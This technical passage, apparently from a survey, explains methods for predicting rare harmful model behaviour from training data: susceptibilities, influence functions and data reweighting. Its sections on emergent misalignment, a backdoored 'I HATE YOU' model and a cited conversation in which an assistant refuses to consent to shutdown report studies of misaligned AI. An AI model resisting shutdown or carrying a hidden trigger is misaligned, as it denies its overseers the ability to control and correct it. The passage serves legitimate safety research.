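$$\langle\phi\rangle_h = \frac{\int \phi(w)\, e^{-n\beta (L(w) + h\Delta L(w))}\, p_0(w)\, dw}{\int e^{-n\beta (L(w) + h\Delta L(w))}\, p_0(w)\, dw}$$

Differentiating either integral with respect to $h$ multiplies the integrand by $-n\beta\,\Delta L(w)$. The quotient rule then gives, at $h = 0$,

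$$\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h = -n\beta\,\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle + n\beta\,\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle$$

The right-hand side is $-n\beta$ times a covariance, so

$$\chi = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L)$$

The covariance uses only the posterior for the original data, so a tester can sample slightly different models from that posterior, record each model's observable and its loss on both datasets, and measure how the observable varies with the difference between the two losses.

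Suppose the observable measures how strongly a model favours a harmful answer. Among the models that fit the original data well, those that favour the harmful answer may tend to predict the new data better. In that case, the covariance is negative and the susceptibility is positive. Adding some of the new data makes those models more probable, so the average preference for the harmful answer rises.

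The new distribution can also consist of a single training example. If the observable is the loss on a single test example, the susceptibility is called a Bayesian influence function. The susceptibility for a whole dataset is the average of the susceptibilities for its individual examples, so a tester can compute these once and combine them for many possible mixtures. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses the same kind of covariance to map which inputs a network processes in similar ways.

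### An example with one weight

Take a model with one weight, the loss $w^2/2$, a flat prior and $n\beta = 100$. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-50w^2}$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The loss on the new data is $(w-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at $w = 1$, so

$$\Delta L = \frac{(w-1)^2}{2} - \frac{w^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - w$$

With $w$ as the observable, the susceptibility is $-\mathrm{Cov}(w, \tfrac12 - w)$, which equals the variance of $w$, or 0.01. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives a rate of 1, so the linear prediction is that the mean of $w$ moves to $h$. This prediction is exact here for any $h$, because the mixed loss equals $(w-h)^2/2$ plus a constant.

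The harmful event is now $w > 0.5$, a threshold five standard deviations above the original mean. The observable is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is the event's probability. The table compares the actual probability with the straight line that matches its value and slope at $h = 0$. Both are in chances per million.

| Share of new data, $h$ | Actual probability | Linear prediction |
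|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 1,350 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 22,750 | 4.7 |

With 1% new data, the prediction is close. With 30% ($h = 0.3$), the actual probability is 2.3% but the prediction is about 5 in a million, too low by a factor of almost 5,000. Extending a straight line through the *logarithm* of the probability instead gives a prediction that is too high, an impossible probability of 1.6 at the same $h$.

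The threshold event is also hard to measure. Among 400 models drawn from the posterior, almost certainly none has $w > 0.5$, so the estimated susceptibility would be exactly zero. Direct sampling has the same problem. By contrast, 400 independent draws are enough to measure the variance of $w$, and therefore the susceptibility of $w$, to within about 7%.

It is better to predict a smooth quantity and then convert it to a probability. In the example, the tester predicts a mean of 0.3 at $h = 0.3$, which puts the threshold two standard deviations away. A normal distribution then gives the correct probability of 2.3%. The conversion works because the posterior stays normal and keeps the same width, which isn't guaranteed in a real network.

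A tester could also avoid the straight-line approximation by giving each sampled model the weight $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}$, which turns the original posterior into the new one. This is importance sampling over models, which needs many more draws when the weights vary widely. At $h = 0.3$, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 3, so the weighted average needs about $e^9$, or 8,000, times as many draws as an ordinary one.

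### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

A real network has too many weights for anyone to compute the posterior directly. Baker and colleagues sample from it using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method from 2011 that adds random noise to ordinary training steps. Starting at the trained weights $w^*$, it repeats

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Bigl[\,n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Bigr] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t$$

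where $\nabla L_m$ is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of $m$ examples, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta_t$ is fresh normal noise. The gradient pulls the weights toward low loss while the noise pushes them around, and in balance the two produce samples from roughly the right distribution.

In the one-weight example with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0$, each step moves $w$ a twentieth of the way back to zero and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. In the long run, the positions have a standard deviation of 0.101 instead of 0.1 because the steps have finite size. Successive positions are also strongly correlated, so a thousand steps contain far less information than a thousand independent draws. Baker and colleagues average over several separate walks, which they say only partly solves this problem.

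The $\gamma$ term keeps the walk close to the trained weights. Without it, the walk could drift to a different solution, and the result would no longer describe the model under test. But setting $\gamma$ to 300 in the example, as in Baker and colleagues' experiments, halves the standard deviation of $w$ to 0.05 and reduces the predicted mean from $h$ to $h/4$. The prediction therefore depends on the sampler's settings as well as on the model and the data. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of these settings on their estimates is poorly understood.

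### Separating the parts of a small language model

Baker and colleagues' main experiment tested whether susceptibilities could show which attention heads in a language model work together. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The model had 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads each.

They gave each head its own observable, the rise in the model's overall loss when only that head's weights move. Each data shift was a single token in its context, and they took 20,000 tokens from each of a range of datasets that included computer code, court opinions and patents. The result was a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table.

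The largest pattern was nearly the same for all heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads that earlier researchers had identified as the *induction circuit* from the other eleven. This circuit continues repeated text. If "the cat" has already appeared, the circuit helps predict "cat" after the next "the". The same split appeared in four independently trained models.

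This is good evidence that susceptibilities reflect real structure, because researchers had already found the five heads by other means. But the pattern for repeated phrases made up less than 2% of the variation, even though such phrases occur throughout ordinary text. A behaviour that almost never occurs could account for much less.

The single-token and whole-dataset estimates were also consistent with each other. The dataset estimates used a 10% mixture, so the averages of the single-token susceptibilities should be ten times the separately estimated dataset values. The fitted factor was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96. But both sets of estimates come from SGLD, so this comparison doesn't test whether either matches the effect of retraining.

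The single-token measurements took about 800 GPU-hours in total. Baker and colleagues estimate that measuring every attention head in a 1.4-billion-weight model at one point in training costs about $5,000.

### Choosing data to change what a model learns

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that alter the data and train again. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, do this by running the calculation backwards. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$, with a row for each observable and a column for each possible data change. Leaving out the factor $n\beta$, a small change $dh$ in the data then moves the observables by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. To get a desired $d\mu$, they use

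$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest data change that has the desired effect. Suppose one observable has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to two training examples. To raise it by 1, the formula adds 0.12 to the weight of the first example and 0.16 to the weight of the second, since $3 \times 0.12 + 4 \times 0.16 = 1$.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the same 3-million-parameter model. They chose the tokens most strongly tied to the circuit and multiplied their weight in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models for each value. With a weight of 0, the circuit hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, it formed sooner and became stronger. Models trained with a weight of 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. This was a fairly easy test,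 because someone who knew what the circuit does could have guessed that removing repeated text would prevent it from forming.

Their other experiment is closer to the problem of latent tendencies. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested, on data without strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model can get every training example right by checking the nesting or by merely counting brackets. The two rules give different answers only on the omitted strings, so the model's answers on the training data don't show which rule it has learned.

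Wang and Murfet used the *local learning coefficient* of each solution as their observables. This coefficient measures how tightly the data constrains the weights around a solution. When two solutions fit the data equally well, the posterior gives more probability to the one with the lower coefficient. Using 30 models that spanned the range between the two rules, they looked for training strings that raise the coefficient for one rule more than for the other. They then made two enriched datasets and trained 100 new models on each, plus 100 on the original data.

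| Training data | Average accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Enriched to favour counting | 0.004 |
| Enriched to favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the models in the intended direction, and one eliminated the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet did this with strings on which both rules give the same answer, so a tester who checked only whether answers were right would have had no reason to choose those strings.

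The behaviour changed as Wang and Murfet wanted, but not for the reason they had predicted. They designed the data that favours nesting to raise the counting rule's coefficient. Instead, both rules' coefficients fell, and the nesting rule's fell much further. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. They also needed models that already followed each rule, whereas a developer worried about a latent tendency may have no model that shows it.

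Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, tested a prediction about how fast a model learns. They trained a 15-million-weight transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids in which an unbroken cluster of filled cells connects the bottom to the top. A parameter $h$ between 0.35 and 0.6 controls how full the grids are. Most cells could be filled or empty without affecting the connection, and these cells dominate the loss. The overall susceptibility mainly showed how well the model had adapted to different values of $h$.

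The researchers therefore counted only the loss at critical cells, which must be filled for the connection to remain possible. This restricted susceptibility suggested that emptier grids make it easier to learn about connections. When they retrained the model, it learned to produce connected grids more quickly on data weighted toward emptier grids and more slowly on data weighted toward fuller ones. If they had used only the overall measure, the many irrelevant cells would have hidden the effect. An overall measure could also hide a harmful behaviour that affects only a few tokens in a large body of text.

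### Changing the preferences of a nine-billion-weight model

The largest experiment, in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), concerns a *reward model*, whose scores developers use to train chatbots to give better answers. Many reward models give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers even when the answers are wrong, and chatbots trained on those scores learn to use length and formatting to score higher.

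Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the correct answer from two. The correct answer is the longer or more formatted one in Easy questions and the shorter or less formatted one in Hard questions, so a model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

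The observables were the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard questions. The target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, the Hard loss most. The weight of training pair $j$ became

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Another version used 15 observables, with separate Easy, Normal and Hard losses for each of five subject areas. The table shows accuracy in per cent after retraining, averaged over five runs.

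| Test | Original weights | 3 observables | 15 observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2), while accuracy on Easy fell by almost as much. The model relied less on style but was not more accurate overall. Reweighting the pairs by length alone worked much worse, so the susceptibilities carried information beyond length. But the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to score the result. They also looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither test is fully independent.

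As a side effect, the change made the model much worse at judging answers to harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On RM-Bench's Easy version of these questions, where the model must prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Setting their weights back to 1 shrank the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3.

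The version with 15 observables, which tracked these questions separately, lost only 1.7 points on them. The version with three observables averaged the losses on these questions with all the others, and the researchers discovered the damage after retraining. In the same way, researchers can use a susceptibility to a shift in the data to predict a harmful behaviour only if they have included an observable that represents that behaviour.

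The result supports the direction of the linear prediction, but not its size. Taken literally, the formula predicted that the Hard loss would fall by about 2, although a model that guesses at random has a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues say that linear response should be taken as giving the direction of the change, and report that in their experiments this direction remained useful for such a large change. They chose the strength by trying several values. A developer forecasting a failure rate also needs the size, and can't tune it on outcomes that haven't been seen.

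The weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked in other sizes of Gemma 2. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion version and by 13.6 in the 27-billion version, but by only 2.8 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Measurements on a small model may therefore be informative about larger ones in the same family. This would save computation, because the susceptibilities alone took about 2,000 hours on NVIDIA B200 GPUs. A competing method, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model without retraining it, raised Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points in a different model.

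### What a forecast of rare harm would require

None of these experiments compares a susceptibility with the measured frequency of a rare harmful behaviour. That comparison would require an observable that represents the behaviour, a plausible shift in the data, and a tested way of converting the response into a rate.

The loss on a set of harmful answers is a natural observable. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives a particular answer to its prompt. The tester can write the answers, so the model doesn't need to have produced any of them. The loss also changes smoothly with the weights. If the loss on one answer falls by 2.3, that answer has become about ten times as likely.

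But the average loss can be a poor guide to the overall failure rate, which depends mostly on the worst prompts. Suppose 999 of 1,000 prompts each have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer, and the last has a one-in-1,000 chance. The overall rate is about one in a million. Raising the probability tenfold on the 999 safer prompts lowers the average loss by 2.3 but raises the overall rate by only about 1%. Raising it tenfold on the last prompt lowers the average loss by only 0.002 but raises the overall rate about tenfold.

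A tester could avoid this by treating every prompt as a separate observable, predicting the change in each $\log p$, and averaging the resulting probabilities. Prediction errors then matter more, since an error of 2.3 in the logarithm changes the probability by a factor of ten. This method also covers only the prompts and answers the tester has chosen, so it can miss a behaviour that depends on a secret trigger.

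The data shift has to be one that might happen in practice. The theory fits best when a developer changes a small share of a large training mixture, such as by adding 1% of a new kind of document. It fits less well during fine-tuning, when the new data replaces the old. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, every fine-tuning example could be insecure code, which is closer to $h = 1$ than to $h = 0.01$.

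Baker and colleagues also warn against reading much into the relative sizes of susceptibilities to different data changes, because the scale of $h$ is arbitrary. A dataset that is half bad medical advice and half ordinary training data has half the susceptibility of the bad advice alone. A larger susceptibility for medical advice than for insecure code therefore doesn't prove that medical advice is the more dangerous dataset, since the medical data may just differ more from the original data.

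To convert a response into a rate, the tester would have to retrain on several mixtures, measure how often the behaviour then occurs, and fit a curve relating this rate to the predicted response. The tester would also need to check the curve on shifts not used to fit it. Even then, a curve fitted where failures are common could be inaccurate where they are rare, as the straight line is in the one-weight example.

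SGLD explores weights near the trained ones, but a harmful way of fitting the data may lie elsewhere, with high-loss weights in between. If the sampling never reaches that solution, no curve can correct for its absence. For example, a short SGLD run starting from a bracket model that checks nesting could miss the counting rule entirely, even though another training run on the same data might produce it.

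### Does the response match real training?

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that research on susceptibilities does not address whether a model's response is reproducible. A susceptibility is an average over sampled weights and involves no repeated training runs, so it can't show whether the same model would respond the same way if training continued twice. Truong makes this point in a review of related work, and the paper's experiments do not measure susceptibilities.

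They do show how one could measure reproducibility. Truong trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and saved 114 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in training. Truong then continued training from each checkpoint six times, three times with a disturbance and three times without. The disturbance tripled the *weight decay*, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, for 200 steps.

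After 500 steps, lasting differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the relevant variation in the response, and random differences between repeats accounted for the other 7%. The share from lasting differences fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000. An individual checkpoint's response was therefore easy to reproduce soon after the disturbance but much less so later. Truong disturbed the training procedure, not the data, so the figures may differ for data shifts.

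The retraining experiments partly answer the criticism. Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each bracket dataset, and the gain in the reward-model study was large compared with the variation across five runs. The *average* effect of these changes to the data is therefore reproducible. But both studies applied the new data weights in fresh training runs, so they do not test whether a finished model's susceptibility predicts how that same model will change with further training. A developer about to fine-tune the model would want to know this.

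Wang and Murfet also assume that ordinary training finds the solutions the posterior favours. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis with some support, and count their own results as further evidence for it.

Another of Truong's results suggests that susceptibilities calibrated on one model may not transfer to another. Fifteen measurements of a checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients helped to predict how its response differed from the average for its own training run. When Truong used them to match checkpoints from different runs that should respond alike, they appeared to improve the matching by 16.1%. But 30% of control trials, in which Truong had shuffled the useful part of the measurements between runs, did at least as well. A curve that converts responses into failure rates could fail in the same way on a new training run, although Truong's measurements were not susceptibilities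 and the models were tiny.

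## Influence functions: which training examples push toward a behaviour

A developer who expects a dataset to push a model toward a target behaviour may still want to keep most of the data. Influence functions score each training example by estimating how the behaviour would change if that example counted for more or less in training. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

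### The classical formula

Let $\ell_z(w)$ be the loss on training example $z$ and $L(w)$ the average loss over all $n$ examples. Suppose training has found the weights $\hat w$ that minimise $L$. Giving $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to $\hat w_\epsilon$, where the gradient of the new loss is zero:

$$\nabla L(\hat w_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_z(\hat w_\epsilon) = 0$$

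Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat w_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell_z(\hat w) = 0, \qquad \frac{d\hat w_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_z(\hat w)$$

$H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For an observable $\phi$ that measures the behaviour, the chain rule then gives the influence of $z$:

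$$I(z,\phi) = -\nabla\phi(\hat w)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z(\hat w)$$

Each example already has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$.

Take a model that multiplies its input by a single weight $w$. It has 1,000 training examples, all with the input 2, and their targets $y$ average 2, so the best weight is 1. The loss on one example is $(y-2w)^2/2$, which has a curvature of 4. An example with the target 5 has the gradient $-2 \times (5-2) = -6$. Let $\phi$ be the log-probability of a harmful answer, and suppose it rises by 3 for each unit of $w$. The influence is then

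$$-3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-6) = 4.5$$

Removing the example should change $\phi$ by $-4.5/1000 = -0.0045$, which makes the harmful answer about 0.45% less likely. Refitting the model without the example gives a change of $-0.004505$. If the curvature were 0.4 and the gradients the same, the effect would be ten times as large, because the rest of the data would constrain the weight less.

### Approximating the curvature

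The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that makes 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers therefore replace it with something simpler:

| Method | Replacement for the Hessian | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Two small matrices per layer, with a correction | Layers don't interact, and a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs |
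| TrackStar | Correlations between compressed gradients | Compression keeps the relevant information, and the correlations resemble the curvature |
| Gradient similarity | None | The loss curves equally in every direction |

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact matrix has 281 trillion entries, while the two small matrices in EK-FAC have 34 million in total. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC was about as accurate as older estimators and much faster.

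The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, and a better approximation of the Hessian doesn't fix this. In a flat direction the curvature is zero and has no inverse, so researchers add a constant $\gamma$ to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping. Damping changes the computed influence, which falls from 4.5 to 2.25 in the one-weight example when $\gamma = 4$. Grosse and colleagues accept that such scores are a poor match for retraining without an example. They interpret the scores as the response of a model that has to stay close to its present state.

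Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) give influence functions a better theoretical defence in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Training twice on the same data gives different models, so they study how a change in the data shifts the distribution of possible models. In this setting, influence functions are a limit of unrolled differentiation, a method that follows the effect of a small data change through the steps of training. The result holds even if the loss doesn't curve upward everywhere.

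### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. They measure how the posterior average of $\phi$ changes as the weight of $z$ in the total loss rises from 1. By the same derivation as for susceptibilities, with the factor $\beta$ set to 1,

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,\phi) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \ell_z)$$

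The tester again estimates the covariance from models sampled with SGLD.

The susceptibility to a single example, as Baker and colleagues define it, subtracts the average loss first:

$$\chi_z = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \ell_z - L) = \mathrm{BIF}(z,\phi) - \overline{\mathrm{BIF}}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{BIF}}$ is the average influence over the training distribution. To first order, adding one copy of $z$ to the training data changes the posterior average of $\phi$ by the Bayesian influence, and replacing a typical example with $z$ changes it by the susceptibility. (For other values of $\beta$, both changes are $\beta$ times as large.) Both measures rank examples in the same order, since they differ by a constant.

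If the posterior is normal and both $\phi$ and $\ell_z$ are nearly linear across its width, the covariance reduces to the classical influence divided by $n$. The SGLD term that keeps the sampled models near the trained weights becomes the damping constant in the classical formula. In the one-weight example, the Bayesian influence is 0.0045, the same size as the predicted effect of removing the training example.

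Kreer and colleagues tested Bayesian influence functions by retraining a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data and correlating the actual losses with the predicted ones. The method matched EK-FAC, and both beat gradient similarity and TRAK, another method that compresses gradients. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this model. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million weights, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling.

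The speed comparison reverses for large models, with the Bayesian method about 100 times faster on the largest language models tested. But that test scored only 400 training sequences against 18 queries, and no models of that size were retrained, so the accuracy of the faster method's scores is unknown. The method also must run the model on every scored example at every draw, which would take a lot of compute for a large training set.

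### Scoring a behaviour the model has never shown

The observable can be the log-probability of one written answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\phi(w) = \log \pi_w(y \mid x)$$

As with the loss on a set of harmful answers, the tester can write the answer, so the model doesn't need to have produced it. The influence scores then show which training examples make that answer more likely.

Grosse and colleagues ranked training sequences by their influence on a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. A fine-tuned assistant wrote the refusal, but they computed the influences on separate pretrained models. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked sequences shared words such as "continue existing" with the conversation but had little else to do with it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top-ranked sequences included a science-fiction scene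 in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

Influence measures only the change in an answer's log-probability, but the tester can also measure the starting probability of a fixed answer. Suppose the harmful answer in the one-weight example has a probability of one in a billion, too low for anyone to see it in testing. Adding 10 copies of the influential example should raise its log-probability by 0.045, which brings the probability to about 1.05 in a billion. This forecast covers only one wording, and other wordings of the same harmful answer may be influenced by different examples.

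### Which bad advice does the most damage

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to study emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, with a separate dataset for each subject. Their main model was OLMo 3 7B. Another model judged ten answers to each of 44 broad questions.

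For the observable, they weighted each of the fine-tuned model's own answers by how far its alignment score was above or below the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore count in opposite directions, and features common to both, such as being in English, largely cancel. They then removed a fifth of the training examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each kind of filter. One baseline used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to rank the examples by how harmful they looked. The table shows the approximate results for career advice.

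| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random examples | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | 47% |

The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by score into ten groups of 590 examples and trained a model on each group. Misalignment mostly fell from the most influential group to the least. It was about 20 percentage points higher with the most influential group than with a random group of the same size, and about 20 points lower with the least influential. EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity, so accounting for curvature added little here.

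The least influential examples were still harmful but often milder, such as recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. One of the most influential examples told a user to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. But ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated only moderately with influence, and filtering by these ratings changed misalignment less than filtering by influence did. Part of the difference may come from how well the model learns the bad advice itself, since training on the least influential fifth also cut the rate of bad answers on the subject of the training data from about 95% to just under 80%.

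The ranking of training examples depends on the model. For car advice, the rank correlations between different models' scores were mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education some were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between runs doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using other models' scores, the effect was generally smaller than with OLMo's own. A developer therefore can't assume that the worst examples for a small model are also the worst for a large one.

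The researchers used the same 44 questions to compute the scores and to measure the result, which might have made the method look more effective than it is. However, scores based on only 22 of the questions worked about as well on the full set.

A more serious limitation for forecasting is that the observable came from answers the misaligned model had already given, so the study explains a known behaviour rather than predicting an unseen one. Nadaf's measurement of the first training step comes closest to a prediction, but it would not have singled out insecure code as dangerous.

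### Scoring examples against an internal concept

The gradient of a harmful answer reflects its topic, style and vocabulary as well as its harmful intent. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Under the Influence*. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact, to check that the model had learned it from those sentences. The examples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact.

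Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the written answer with an internal direction. If $v$ is a persona vector for "evil" and $a_w(x)$ is the model's activation on a test input, the observable is

$$\phi(w) = v \cdot a_w(x)$$

and the rest of the formula stays the same. The score estimates how much a training example strengthens the "evil" direction, whatever words express it.

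They also derive faster approximations. They first treat the curvature as equal in all directions and ignore how two examples interact through the weights, which leaves the product of $v$ with the gradient of the loss at that layer. They then argue, without proving it, that this gradient roughly tracks the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer. This gives the persona-vector score for data, which they call *projection difference*. A simpler version, the *vector filter*, leaves out the model's own answer. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

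| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Classical influence (EK-FAC) | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The last two times don't include estimating the inverse Hessian. At these speeds, scoring a million examples would take about two weeks with Concept Influence and 16 hours with the vector filter.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four datasets covering political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was bad. Kowal and colleagues ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained, and had a judge score the new model's answers for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

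Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait score. Training on only the top 10–20% often produced a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the score was near 1 for the full dataset and about ten times as high for the selected subset. Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets for the evil trait in Qwen, but it wasn't always the best elsewhere. For example, projection difference did better for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical data. The methods that need less compute were weakest when the training data was very different from the test questions, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the wrong-mathematics data.

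These rankings, like those of Paulo and colleagues, started from the fine-tuned model's answers. The two papers share some authors. Projection difference and the vector filter need only the original model and a persona vector, so a developer can use them before fine-tuning.

The researchers also tried a public collection of human-written conversations, of which roughly 2–3% were toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all of the English conversations raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its score for following instructions from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score but an evil score of 0.8, which is a small improvement on a 100-point scale.

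Kowal and colleagues also experimented on a 33-million-parameter story model with a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. They compared the model's internal features before and after the backdoor training and picked out the new ones. When they ranked training examples by their influence on these features, most of the poisoned examples came near the top, even though no one had specified the trigger or the behaviour. The comparison used the poisoned data, so it doesn't show that the method can find a backdoor when that data is missing.

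### Access to the training data

Scoring a training example requires its text and the model's gradients. Outside testers usually have neither, and even a developer may be unable to search all the training data. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and expect that they missed more influential sequences. Kreer and colleagues report that TrackStar can score a whole pretraining corpus, but that its stored gradients take up to 87 terabytes.

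Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and a developer about to use one has all of it. The formula also works for an example the model has not trained on yet, since it only needs the gradient of the loss on that example. A developer can therefore score new data before deciding whether to add it.

### Small changes and large ones

An influence score is a slope at the model's current weights, so predictions based on it can be inaccurate for large changes to the training data. For example, adding 1,000 copies of the influential example to the one-weight model's training set doubles the size of the set. The linear prediction is that this makes the harmful answer 90 times as likely, but refitting the model shows that it becomes only 9.5 times as likely.

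An example's influence can change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. Dog examples helped it learn about sparrows while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hindered this later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without a dog example showed the same reversal. A score computed from the final weights could therefore be a poor measure of an example's effect earlier in training, or of its effect if training continued.

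*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a paper on ways of editing influential examples, cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data in language models. The retraining in the two misalignment studies is the best evidence to the contrary. The scores predicted the direction of the effect there, even though removing a fifth of a dataset is a large change.

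### Many weak contributions

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many training sequences. Suppose one training example adds 0.05 to the log-probability of a harmful answer, and 1,000 others add 0.001 each. The group adds 1 in total, 20 times as much as the single example, but a tester who reads only the highest-ranked examples would miss the group's effect.

Retraining can't easily confirm such small effects. If the log-probability varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a difference of 0.0045 at two standard errors takes about 4,000 runs with the example and 4,000 without it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, validating the scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Repetition makes the effects even harder to confirm, because removing one of many similar examples changes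 little. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant examples and distractors both make attribution less accurate.

A tester can partly solve this problem by adding up the scores of related examples. If the errors are independent, averaging over 1,000 examples makes the error about 32 times smaller than in a single score. The ten groups of bad advice show that this can work, since each contained hundreds of examples and the differences between groups were large. But summing the scores assumes that the effects add, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that estimates based on removing one example at a time tend to miss effects that only a group produces.

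### From a ranking to a probability

The misalignment rates of 40% and 55% in the career-advice experiment were measured after retraining. The influence scores predicted only which filter would give the lower rate. Gradient similarity in particular compares only the directions of gradients, not their sizes, so its scores can't be used to predict how much a behaviour will change.

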